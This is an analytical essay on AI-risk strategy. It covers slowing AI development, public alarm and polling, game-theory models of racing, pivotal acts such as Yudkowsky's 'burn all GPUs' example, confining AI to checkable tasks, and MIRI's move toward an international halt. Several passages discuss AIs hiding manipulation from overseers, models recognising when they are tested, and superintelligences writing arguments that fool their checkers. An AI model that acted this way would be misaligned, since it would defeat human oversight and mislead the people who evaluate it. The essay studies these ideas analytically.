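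Some of the work did move abroad. In 1980 the American doctor Martin Cline gave genetically modified cells to one patient in Israel and another in Italy. But researchers met resistance in other countries too. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov met fierce opposition inside and outside Russia when he said he intended to edit embryos, according to Croydon's *Writing Our Genetic Future* (2022). *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries, which found that 25 banned human genome editing by law and four by guidelines, while nine had ambiguous rules and one was classed as restrictive. China was among the four with guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than laws.

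These countries reached similar rules without a treaty, although scientists did talk to one another. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes a 2015 international summit whose organisers included members of the American, British and Chinese academies. The organisers said nobody should use heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favour of it.

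The restraint may not last. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes several American start-ups that hope to edit embryos, one of which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. A co-founder then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on donated embryos and hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which couples travel to countries with looser rules.

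Meanwhile, researchers used the time to develop base editing and prime editing, which are more accurate than the method available in 2018. They could do this because most of the opposition was to making gene-edited babies, not to studying cells. If heritable editing ever becomes safe, the delay will have spared some children from the earlier, cruder method.

AI would be harder to hold back this way than embryo editing. He Jiankui broke the rules on embryo editing without causing a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky's argument implies that rules on AI would work only if nobody broke them. A country that refuses to edit embryos also has little to fear from one that does, because an enhanced child takes twenty years to grow up, while an AI company can gain an advantage in months. And the dangerous step in AI may happen inside the laboratory, so a rule that restricted only the use of research might come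 too late.

### Mowshowitz's analysis

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, responded to the chat within weeks in *Attempted gears analysis of AGI intervention discussion* (Mowshowitz, 2021). He rewrote the chat as a list of claims to check each against his own opinion. He condensed the list to 42 claims and agreed with 37 of them without relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. He was less sure that current methods would lead to AGI or that MIRI's mathematical approach was a dead end.

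His paraphrase of the exchange on public fear was harsher than the original. He wrote that getting the public into an uproar "seems worse than useless", though Yudkowsky had said he was not dismissing the strategy.

The shorter list left out both slowing AI down and the danger of backfire. When a reader asked about them in the comments, Mowshowitz replied that he strongly agreed with Yudkowsky on both. He said there were too many competitors next in line for anything to work unless it was far more universal, and that making the public broadly aware and afraid would probably lead to counterproductive action. He offered this as an unofficial 43rd claim.

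Another reader asked which counterproductive actions he had in mind. Someone else pointed out many steps between paying researchers not to publish and terrifying the public, such as regulating chipmakers or removing Facebook and Nvidia from ethical investment funds, and asked where he would draw the line. These were good questions, because a campaign for a specific chip rule is easier to steer than general alarm. Mowshowitz's agreement is also only weak support for Yudkowsky, since by his own account their views of the world were already very similar.

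Before publishing, Mowshowitz consulted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who made several claims more precise and often less gloomy. In one correction, Bensinger said that a careful project would take 50% longer or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever was less, if it hurried where it could but kept its chance of success above 25%. The careful project would need three years if the reckless one needed two, or twelve if the reckless one needed ten.

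That gap is much smaller than the "50 years" Yudkowsky offhandedly gave for one slow approach. It applies only if researchers already know how to align an AGI, which he thought would take a miracle. If they did, a two-year delay could be enough to save everyone, provided it held back the reckless project and not the careful one, but public fear would probably slow both.

### What a delay is worth

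A delay improves the chance of survival only if something useful happens during it. Let h be the chance in any one year that something turns up which would let humanity survive, such as a method of alignment. If the delay lasts D years, then

chance that it turns up during the delay = 1 − (1 − h)ᴰ

The table shows the result for a few illustrative values.

| Yearly chance h | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 2 years | Delay of 30 years |
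|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | over 99% |

When Yudkowsky asked what the delay was for, he was in effect treating h as close to zero. If h is exactly zero, the only advantage of a thirty-year delay over a three-month one is that people get to live through the extra years. He accepted in the preface that this is worth something.

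A campaign can also do harm. Suppose the chance of survival without it is S, the delay adds a chance g of finding a solution that would otherwise have come too late, and the frightened public then lets somebody use a solution with probability u. Then

chance of survival with the campaign = u × (S + (1 − S) × g)

If the campaign gains two years at h = 5%, it improves the odds only if u is above 53% when S is 10%, or above 91% when S is 50%. People who think they are probably doomed have less to lose if a campaign backfires. Yudkowsky's pessimism was therefore a reason to risk the campaign, unless he was also right that hardly anything useful would happen in the extra time. The participant who doubted that fear was almost certain to block the project was asking about u, but he never estimated it.

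The value of extra time depends largely on how people would use it. The obvious use is more alignment research, but Yudkowsky thought most of the field's work would be useless for superintelligence and that more money mainly produced more poor work. If so, two more years of the same research would achieve little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would be almost worthless, but a thirty-year one might be enough. Amodei is more hopeful about what an extra year or two could achieve, and if he is right, even a short delay would be valuable.

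A two-year delay could be long enough to set up the closed research projects that Yudkowsky wanted, since that would require no breakthrough. But the delay would help only if the miracle came.

People could also use the time to negotiate. A year of delay is worth far more if it leads to an agreement that lasts twenty years, so a short delay may be worthwhile even without a breakthrough in alignment.

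A much longer delay might allow people to enhance human intelligence, the first example on Arbital's list of pivotal acts. Two years would be too short, because enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do research. Thirty years might be enough, but public hostility to genetic modification, the same sort of fear that might hold back AI, is already holding back this work.

A delay could make matters worse if chips kept improving, because more groups would be able to build an AGI when the delay ended.

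### Grace's case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, thought people worried about extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. She was unsure whether any particular attempt was a good idea, but tentatively guessed that it was. She objected most strongly to the double standard of people who were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine but thought it delusional to try to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

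She argued that people often hold back technologies, including valuable ones. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also listed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and recreational drugs. In 1975, after a voluntary moratorium, researchers who were combining DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on rules for their own experiments.

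Grace added that progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think and that people make real choices about technology.

Many of her examples are technologies that were restrained in some places but not others. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, fracking transformed the American oil industry, and farmers in North and South America grow large amounts of genetically modified crops. Campaigners could still reduce the use of those technologies, but partial success would not be enough if one AGI can kill everyone. The strongest example on her list is human genetic modification, which hardly anyone pursues anywhere, even though it might make a country more competitive. The strep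 A vaccine also shows how much harm too much caution can do.

Grace thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country has an incentive to break. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know they wouldn't enjoy it. If AGI would kill whoever builds it, she argued, spreading accurate information might achieve much of what a treaty would. Social pressure can also affect people who don't accept the reasons behind it. For example, even people who think Victorian clothes look better rarely wear them in the street.

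This comparison assumes that the danger is as obvious as the taste of sand, but the heads of the leading laboratories kept building AI even after warning of it.

The blogger Scott Alexander had raised the objection that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States and let less careful countries win an arms race. Grace replied with a series of simple games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each does better by building whatever the other does. She then added a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. The first player's average results become:

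| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **First player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does, so they can both hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

Her numbers also show how large the risk must be to deter building. If q is the probability that building destroys everything, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20q on average, which is worse than holding back once q is above 45%. Against a player who builds, building gives −1 − 10q and holding back gives −10, so building is better until q reaches 90%. Below 45% the game is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% holding back is better whatever the other player does.

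Grace reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%. With these payoffs, somebody who believed that would race. But she had invented the payoffs for illustration, and said extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, within that 5 to 10% range. A campaign that persuaded builders that the risk was somewhat higher could then change what was in their own interest.

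In Grace's more detailed model, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and part of each one's safety work helps the other. In one example, the rival does no safety work and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because half the benefit of that work reaches the winning rival. Grace admitted that her models were flawed. The result also depends on the safety work being effective and the rival using it, and Yudkowsky doubted that anybody knew how to do such work.

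Another common objection was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray AI researchers who were friends of the safety community. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technological progress. He also expected it to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace answered that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so caution is in their interest too. She said that a bad reaction from them was a risk to consider, but that asking for caution was not a betrayal.

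Grace also disputed the assumption that nobody could convince the public of the danger. She found it easy to discuss with strangers, and recalled a make-up artist who ranted to her at length about advanced AI. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. In 2026 several of those leaders called for a slower pace, and their companies delayed some work by a few weeks.

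Grace noted that a one-year delay gives humanity eight billion more person-years, of which only a tiny part has to go to something useful. Politics and public opinion can also change quickly, as they did in February 2020, so a year's delay might lead people to accept a longer one. She thought two years might be too low an estimate of the delay, because regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more. She also thought some people who worried about AI treated any temporary delay as worthless.

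She also answered the fear that the public would react in the wrong way. She argued that ignorant regulators can still slow a broad field, if that is the only aim, because most regulatory mistakes slow things down. The American rule on embryos supports her, because Congress stopped mitochondrial replacement without aiming at it. But it supports Yudkowsky too, since indiscriminate regulators may also obstruct the project that could use a breakthrough. And if officials respond to public fear by funding a national project, they may speed up progress.

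Grace took seriously the possibility of a badly timed slowdown. If AI can be slowed only by a limited amount, it may be better to wait until the systems are more advanced and safety researchers can learn more from them. Bensinger's figure also supports waiting, because a two-year delay would be most valuable once somebody knew how to align an AGI. However, campaigners can't save public alarm until it is most useful, and a law may take years to pass.

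Grace was less sympathetic to the worry that a halt might never end, which sounded "wild" to her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later raised a similar worry, that fear might go too far and leave humanity without AGI forever. According to Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom considered this unlikely but tragic, and Yudkowsky has often agreed that never building AGI would be a tragedy. The 34-year refusal in genetics makes the worry more plausible than Grace thought.

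### What public alarm has done since 2023

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked all laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that year. The letter therefore didn't produce even the three-month delay that Yudkowsky had mentioned as a low estimate.

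Public warnings don't seem to have lost much goodwill either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If such warnings had made enemies of the laboratories, their leaders would hardly have signed one themselves. Grace was closer to the truth about this than Byrnes or Yudkowsky.

In October 2025 the institute organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. This statement was a better answer to Yudkowsky's question about what a delay is for, because it set conditions for ending the ban rather than a number of months.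 But the statement didn't say how to meet those conditions, and the leading laboratories continued to build more capable models.

Public concern about AI grew quickly at first. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% of 11,201 adults in August 2023. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the August 2023 result partly to a general foreboding about the future. In June 2025 the share was 50% of 5,023 adults. Grace was right that opinion can change within months, but concern then stopped growing while AI systems became much more powerful.

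Pew's question is about daily life, so a person worried about jobs or fake videos would give the same answer as one worried about extinction. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI, and 64% thought developers should not create it until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and it is easy to agree that something dangerous should be proven safe. Neither survey shows that many people would change their vote over AI, which matters more to politicians than whether voters are worried.

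Yudkowsky's prediction about national races has held up better than his prediction about goodwill. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read series of essays that superintelligence was close and very dangerous, and that the United States had to reach it before China. That November, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In 2026 the same rivalry led Trump to ask companies not to slow down.

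It is less clear that public fear of AI caused any of this. The American controls on chip exports began before ChatGPT and before most voters had thought about AGI, so officials did not need a public scare to start competing. The commission worried that China would get AGI first, and most politicians who favour a race play down the danger. Aschenbrenner did use the danger of AI as a reason to hurry, as Yudkowsky had feared, but he was writing more for investors and officials than for a frightened public.

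## From failed coordination to a single decisive use of aligned AI

If laboratories can't coordinate to hold off on building AGI, governments won't force them to, and public fear leads to only a short delay, someone would have to stop the remaining developers without their agreement. Yudkowsky thought only a very powerful aligned AGI could do that.

This inference describes what success would require but gives no reason to expect success. Yudkowsky thought aligning such a system would take a miracle.

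### An AGI that designs nanosystems

When a participant asked whether his example of an AGI that designs nanosystems was just a stand-in for some superpower, Yudkowsky said he really expected it. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what machines built molecule by molecule could do, and Yudkowsky treated those results as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could build. Living cells rely on proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces between their parts. A machine that used covalent bonds throughout, the kind that make diamond hard, could be much stronger and handle far more power in the space of a bacterium.

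He also pointed to his 2008 prediction that a superintelligence would solve protein folding, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Sceptics had asked how he could know. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem, though it was far from superintelligent. That counts in his favour, but predicting the shape of a natural protein is a long way from designing a microscopic factory. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines couldn't place atoms with the control Drexler wanted, and nobody has yet built one of Drexler's systems.

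Yudkowsky's argument could hold even if Smalley was right, because an AGI might find some other way to disable its rivals' hardware. The argument depends only on the claim that an AGI able to stop everyone could also kill everyone.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could align such a system in time, because developers can train it safely only while it is weak. They might correct a young AGI whenever they notice it manipulating people, and then make it far more capable. He compared this to teaching it that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts. A much smarter version would probably work out from the rest of arithmetic that the answer is 4. He expected a lesson against manipulation to fail in the same way, because manipulating people helps with almost any goal. The developers couldn't then correct the mistake, because the AGI would have killed them.

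A participant thought that faults of this kind would show up earlier, in weaker systems, and that any AI good enough to be useful would need deeper corrections than a patch. Yudkowsky answered that a very smart system would also have a reason to hide what it was doing. Later evidence partly supports both views. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time, but people discovered this while the models were still too weak to kill everyone.

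Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he argued, they had to succeed on the first dangerous attempt, and before their competitors caught up.

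### Confining AI to tasks that people can check

One participant in the chat proposed using weaker systems to gain time. Developers would use AI only for well-specified problems and limit what it could do in each. Human supervisors would approve an action only if they understood why it was good, and reject anything strange even if it scored well. The participant admitted that this wouldn't work for superintelligence, but hoped it would give people time to study early AGIs before the AGIs killed them. The participant compared the idea to "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), Drexler's later proposal to rely on many specialised AI services instead of one general agent.

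Yudkowsky answered that people could use AIs too weak to fool them for many things, such as generating pictures of cats, but that none of these uses would stop the next group from building an unaligned AGI. An AGI that designed nanosystems would be powerful enough to stop them, but nobody could check its work. A person can't look at a DNA sequence, or a long string of instructions for a microscopic factory, and reliably predict what will happen if somebody builds it.

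A participant then raised scalable oversight, which means giving the supervisors AI assistants whose work people can check. Yudkowsky said he had never seen a plausible account of how thoughts that people can understand would combine into a trustworthy design that they can't understand. Someone suggested that people could check an argument for the design's safety without understanding the whole design. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write an argument that fooled its readers or even somehow took control of them, so they would need a reason to trust the superintelligence before reading its argument.

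The participant proposed designing nanosystems by the steps people would take without AI, and automating only the steps people knew how to check, rather than starting with a superintelligence. The participant asked whether the real disagreement was over whether designing nanosystems requires superintelligence. Yudkowsky didn't answer that question, but replied that the method was decades too slow, and compared it to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He also expected errors whenever developers trained a fast system to imitate a slow, careful one.

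Yudkowsky's complaint that the method is too slow is weaker than his complaint that nobody can check a superintelligence, because the complaint about speed depends on how soon rivals catch up. A safe method that takes 50 years is too slow for a project with a two-year lead, but fast enough for a 50-year moratorium. He also judged the proposal by whether it would save the world, although its author had claimed only that it might give people time to learn something.

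In another conversation with Yudkowsky on a similar question, Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using narrow systems, including training one to help when another lacked data. Yudkowsky thought that inventing nanotechnology would take new concepts, which AlphaFold could not produce. He argued that experiments were too expensive to supply a billion training examples, and that an AI trained on too little data couldn't supply the rest. He also asked why a system that could reason about such unfamiliar subjects wouldn't notice that the world contained humans, or notice itself. He could imagine a machine doing science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would have surprised him.

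Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, which computers had mastered without very deep thought. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and models have since worked on research problems. These results are encouraging for confined AI, because a simple program can check a formal proof no matter what wrote it. They are weaker evidence about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had said that the tasks AI masters unexpectedly early turn out to need only shallow thought. Any early success can be counted as shallow on that view, so it is hard to say what would have changed his mind short of a narrow system designing a nanosystem.

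### "Burn all GPUs"

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that a pivotal act has to happen while only one or a few groups have AGI. He reused the example he had given Ngo, now calling it "burn all GPUs". He said he didn't advocate it because the nanomachines would have to find chips in a complicated open world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align.

He chose burning the GPUs as his example partly because he could truthfully say he didn't support it. He expected every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people treat as politically acceptable, so anything he seriously recommended would cause outrage. He called burning the GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If the estimate were exactly right, he said, burning them would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny supporting it.

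He also used the example to test other people's proposals, asking how a proposed method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many proposals failed immediately because the system they described either couldn't do anything so powerful or would be no easier to align. A sponge is perfectly safe, he wrote, but building one doesn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. Similarly, he argued that if DeepMind read its system's thoughts, saw that it was planning to kill people and refused to run it, somebody else would run another one two years later.

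Late in 2022 a member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, gave the leading laboratories similar but milder advice, which was to aim for whichever pivotal act was easiest to align while still ending the period of danger. Yudkowsky had called the idea behind this advice the principle of minimality. Under this principle, an act ranks as safer if it requires less dangerous thinking from the AI, even if its physical steps look alarming. For example, an AI that searches for strategies in one field is less dangerous than one that searches every field at once. But the staff member also said that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment and knew of no research direction that offered significant hope.

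Another reader questioned whether to give laboratories this advice at all. The reader argued that a pivotal act would take very good judgement, and that people racing to build more capable AI had already shown poor judgement.

### Whether a weaker system could be enough

Yudkowsky denied that there were any "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions that would stop all the other AI builders but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He argued that people can't already stop the other builders without advanced AI, because those builders don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. They would therefore need an AI to find a plan that they couldn't have found themselves. But then they also couldn't work out all the plan's effects, so they couldn't check it before the AI carried it out. The AI couldn't learn by practising either, because nobody would get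 a thousand failed attempts at a task like destroying the world's GPUs.

The argument assumes that people can't yet stop the other builders because nobody has had a good enough idea, but they may instead lack time, labour or political support. An AI that did familiar work much faster, such as finding flaws in software or searching data-centre records for signs of forbidden training, might make a policy practical even if people understood every step of it. That might be enough if most governments were trying to stop the builders, but probably not if most supported them.

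A reader of Andrew Critch's first essay on pivotal acts described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could make an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a world ruler would need no AI. Realistic plans need some of each, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. Yudkowsky assumed very little political ability, so he concluded that the AI would have to be extremely powerful.

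Nate Soares had noticed the same issue while moderating the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He thought one of their two main disagreements was about how easy it would be to end the dangerous period through politics, or with AI systems too weak to be frightening.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*. He had heard dozens of people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. But he didn't think this meant the first group had to stop the others. He argued that before reaching AGI, a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it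 could show to influential outsiders who would then help regulate AI.

He also argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, so other institutions stop trusting it. As the laboratory grows, its members start to suspect colleagues who think differently. Once they have a powerful technology, they feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Rivals hear about the plan, perhaps from former employees, and take more risks to get AGI first.

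Critch wanted humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance with devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objected to AGI developers making the plans.

One commenter replied that the people Critch criticised weren't committing a fallacy and were just more pessimistic than he was. The commenter added that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. Under the LessWrong copy of *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch insisted that people who consider only the act ignore the harm done by years of intending it. Another commenter accepted that such intentions cause problems, but said what mattered was whether aiming for the act was worth it overall.

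Some illustrative numbers show how much this depends on a person's view of politics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments and laboratories solve the problem together, and that one laboratory's plan for a pivotal act lowers this to 7% by spreading distrust. Let T be the chance that the act works once politics has failed. Then

chance of survival with the plan = 0.07 + 0.93 × T

The plan improves the odds if T is above about 3%. If politics starts with a 40% chance of success and the plan lowers that chance to 30%, T has to be above about 14%. So two people can agree about how an aggressive plan affects other laboratories and still disagree about whether to make one.

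In June, Critch argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could together achieve what others wanted from a single act. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if various states and companies designed the parts and installed them in their own territories. He didn't predict that humanity would manage such a process, but he thought it safer and more practical than relying on one institution.

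Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and the violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. Yudkowsky was right that the network would need some way to deal with unwilling countries. But a coalition of governments can inspect data centres without being a world dictatorship, and his question applies equally to any binding ban on AGI, including the one MIRI later proposed.

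Rob Bensinger of MIRI also replied to Critch, saying that people were using "safer" in two senses. A cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, yet make one more likely overall if its caution lets somebody else cause it. He compared this to American regulators in early 2020, who prevented harm from faulty Covid tests by blocking tests, but made the epidemic worse. He also suggested a less destructive act, in which an AGI could help make fast, detailed simulations of the brains of the best human thinkers. Thousands of copies could then watch the world's AGI projects and intervene only where necessary.

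Bensinger mainly wanted people to be able to discuss both approaches without stigma. He thought that if humanity survived, there was about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be the reason. A commenter who disagreed with him gave similar odds for acts planned in advance.

Another commenter argued that a laboratory's intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would persuade its owners to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one, and rivals would foresee this. This seems unlikely to reassure a rival, because before the AGI exists, nobody knows what it will advise or whether it will be aligned.

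Critch had been relieved that no successful laboratory planned a pivotal act. A similar idea, with nations rather than laboratories acting, later became respectable. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that democracies use a lead in powerful AI to gain military superiority, while offering to share the benefits with countries that joined them. By Critch's reasoning, such a proposal gives China another reason to speed up its AI development.

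Critch's alternative also has a mixed record. AI companies have shown outsiders many surprising capabilities since 2022, but governments have done much more to study AI than to restrain it. An immune system like the one he proposes would require far more cooperation.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano was one of the few alignment researchers Yudkowsky had praised in the chat. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that with ten more people like him "something might go right". Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted the danger, so his objections didn't depend on confidence in governments.

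Christiano thought no single act needed to be pivotal. Aligned systems could lower the risk by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking the opportunities for easy growth that an unaligned system would otherwise exploit. He expected that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker AIs would already have transformed research or done serious harm in more ordinary ways. A reader of the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky similarly imagined partly aligned systems gradually making later ones safer.

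Christiano also objected to how much power a laboratory would have. One that could burn every GPU could also dictate terms to every government, and states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that preferring this to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about how politics would go, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown the expertise to justify it.

Yudkowsky had already given part of his answer in his conversation with Ngo, where he expected the developers of narrow AI to take easy profits in lightly regulated businesses, such as artificial companions, and not to transform mining, steelmaking or medicine. He therefore expected the world to be much the same when AGI arrived. Bensinger added, in his reply to Critch, that careful projects would be much slower than careless ones. This is a serious problem for the gradual picture, since aligned systems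 can't take opportunities away from unaligned ones if they are always a generation behind. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* had suggested that a safe leading AI could protect people by deploying vaccines and deterring attackers, but later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake it.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts have each had some success. As Christiano expected, weaker AI systems have been useful for years before anyone has built a superintelligence. But a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) thought the two men's records didn't differ hugely. Christiano had given lower odds than Yudkowsky to an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The commenter also reported that Christiano now put only a 40% chance on a slow transition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A faster transition would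 leave less time for many small improvements to add up.

### A moratorium as a pivotal act

A moratorium that kept everyone from building an unaligned AGI would fit the usual definition of a pivotal act, except that an AI is expected to carry out such an act. Yudkowsky reasons from the failure of ordinary agreements to the success of one group's AGI, but these differ both in how many actors take part and in whether they use advanced AI.

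| | Without advanced AI | With an aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor** | A single state destroys the world's advanced chip plants | A laboratory's AGI disables every GPU |
| **Many actors** | States enforce a moratorium on AGI | States and companies jointly run an AI immune system |

Even if laboratories can't reach a voluntary agreement, an enforced moratorium and a joint project that uses AI remain as options. Yudkowsky had to rule out both to conclude that the only option left was for one laboratory to act alone with an AGI, but in the chat he largely assumed both would fail.

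In a later forum discussion, one commenter said that pivotal acts need not be unilateral, and that a moratorium would be one if it helped. The commenter doubted that states could sustain an ordinary moratorium for as long as alignment research needed. AI systems built for limited tasks might help by improving computer security and chip monitoring. The other participant still regarded any act that used superhuman enforcement tools as unilateral in practice, because it would surprise nearly everyone with influence, and expected the resulting distrust and conflict to increase the danger.

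How long a moratorium has to last depends on what people expect without it. In an earlier discussion about destroying chip plants, a reader said that anyone who expected AGI to kill everyone within six months to two years should consider another ten years pivotal. Ten years would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. But Arbital's standard requires a large difference a billion years later, so ten years would count only if people used them to change the eventual outcome.

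A moratorium based on controlling chips would also get harder to maintain as algorithms improved. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in seven years and 50 in fourteen. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the great powers could probably keep control for the first seven years if they held all the AI training chips and AGI were more like a nuclear weapon. He was more worried about the period after someone discovered a fundamentally better way to build AI, when governments might have to control individual GPUs.

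## How MIRI came to call for an international halt

When Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed chip controls in 2021, MIRI was not campaigning for a moratorium, and it had avoided public campaigns for most of the previous decade. In 2013 it decided to shift effort from outreach to mathematics, and from 2018 it kept most of its new research secret. Its 2017 plan was for a careful project to build an aligned AGI with just enough ability to end the period of danger. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost confidence in the research meant to make this possible, but they took more than two years to settle on another plan.

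### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should try to improve the odds of survival a little without expecting to succeed. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so doubling them added the same amount whether they started at 1:1000 or 1:10.

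Because of the date, readers couldn't tell how much of this was a joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Rob Bensinger replied that only the title and the answer to the final question were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and its staff didn't all share Yudkowsky's outlook. When Bensinger surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, only five answered, and they put the chance of an AI disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

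Bensinger also recalled that Soares had once been more hopeful, putting humanity's chance of success above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico. The spirit of cooperation there had impressed Soares, and some important people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered his estimate when the political situation got worse, and again when he decided those people understood less than he had thought. So his forecasts had depended partly on coordination well before MIRI campaigned for it.

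Grant Demaree, a reader, argued in a comment on the April post that Yudkowsky's despair about alignment was a reason to try policy. If alignment looked impossible even with 30 years and huge amounts of money, he wrote, then a very hard policy looked easy by comparison. He thought policy had a better than 50% chance of working if people tried it seriously. Yudkowsky told him to get a ban on gain-of-function research first. He said people would gain valuable experience if the campaign succeeded, and "foolish optimists" would lose their optimism sooner if it failed. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky had ever talked to anyone who had led a successful government campaign, and how he would explain the existence of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

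MIRI later adopted Demaree's comparison between the two routes, though not his 50%.

### The proposal in *TIME*

In March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in an open letter, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought the institute was asking for too little. In the article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

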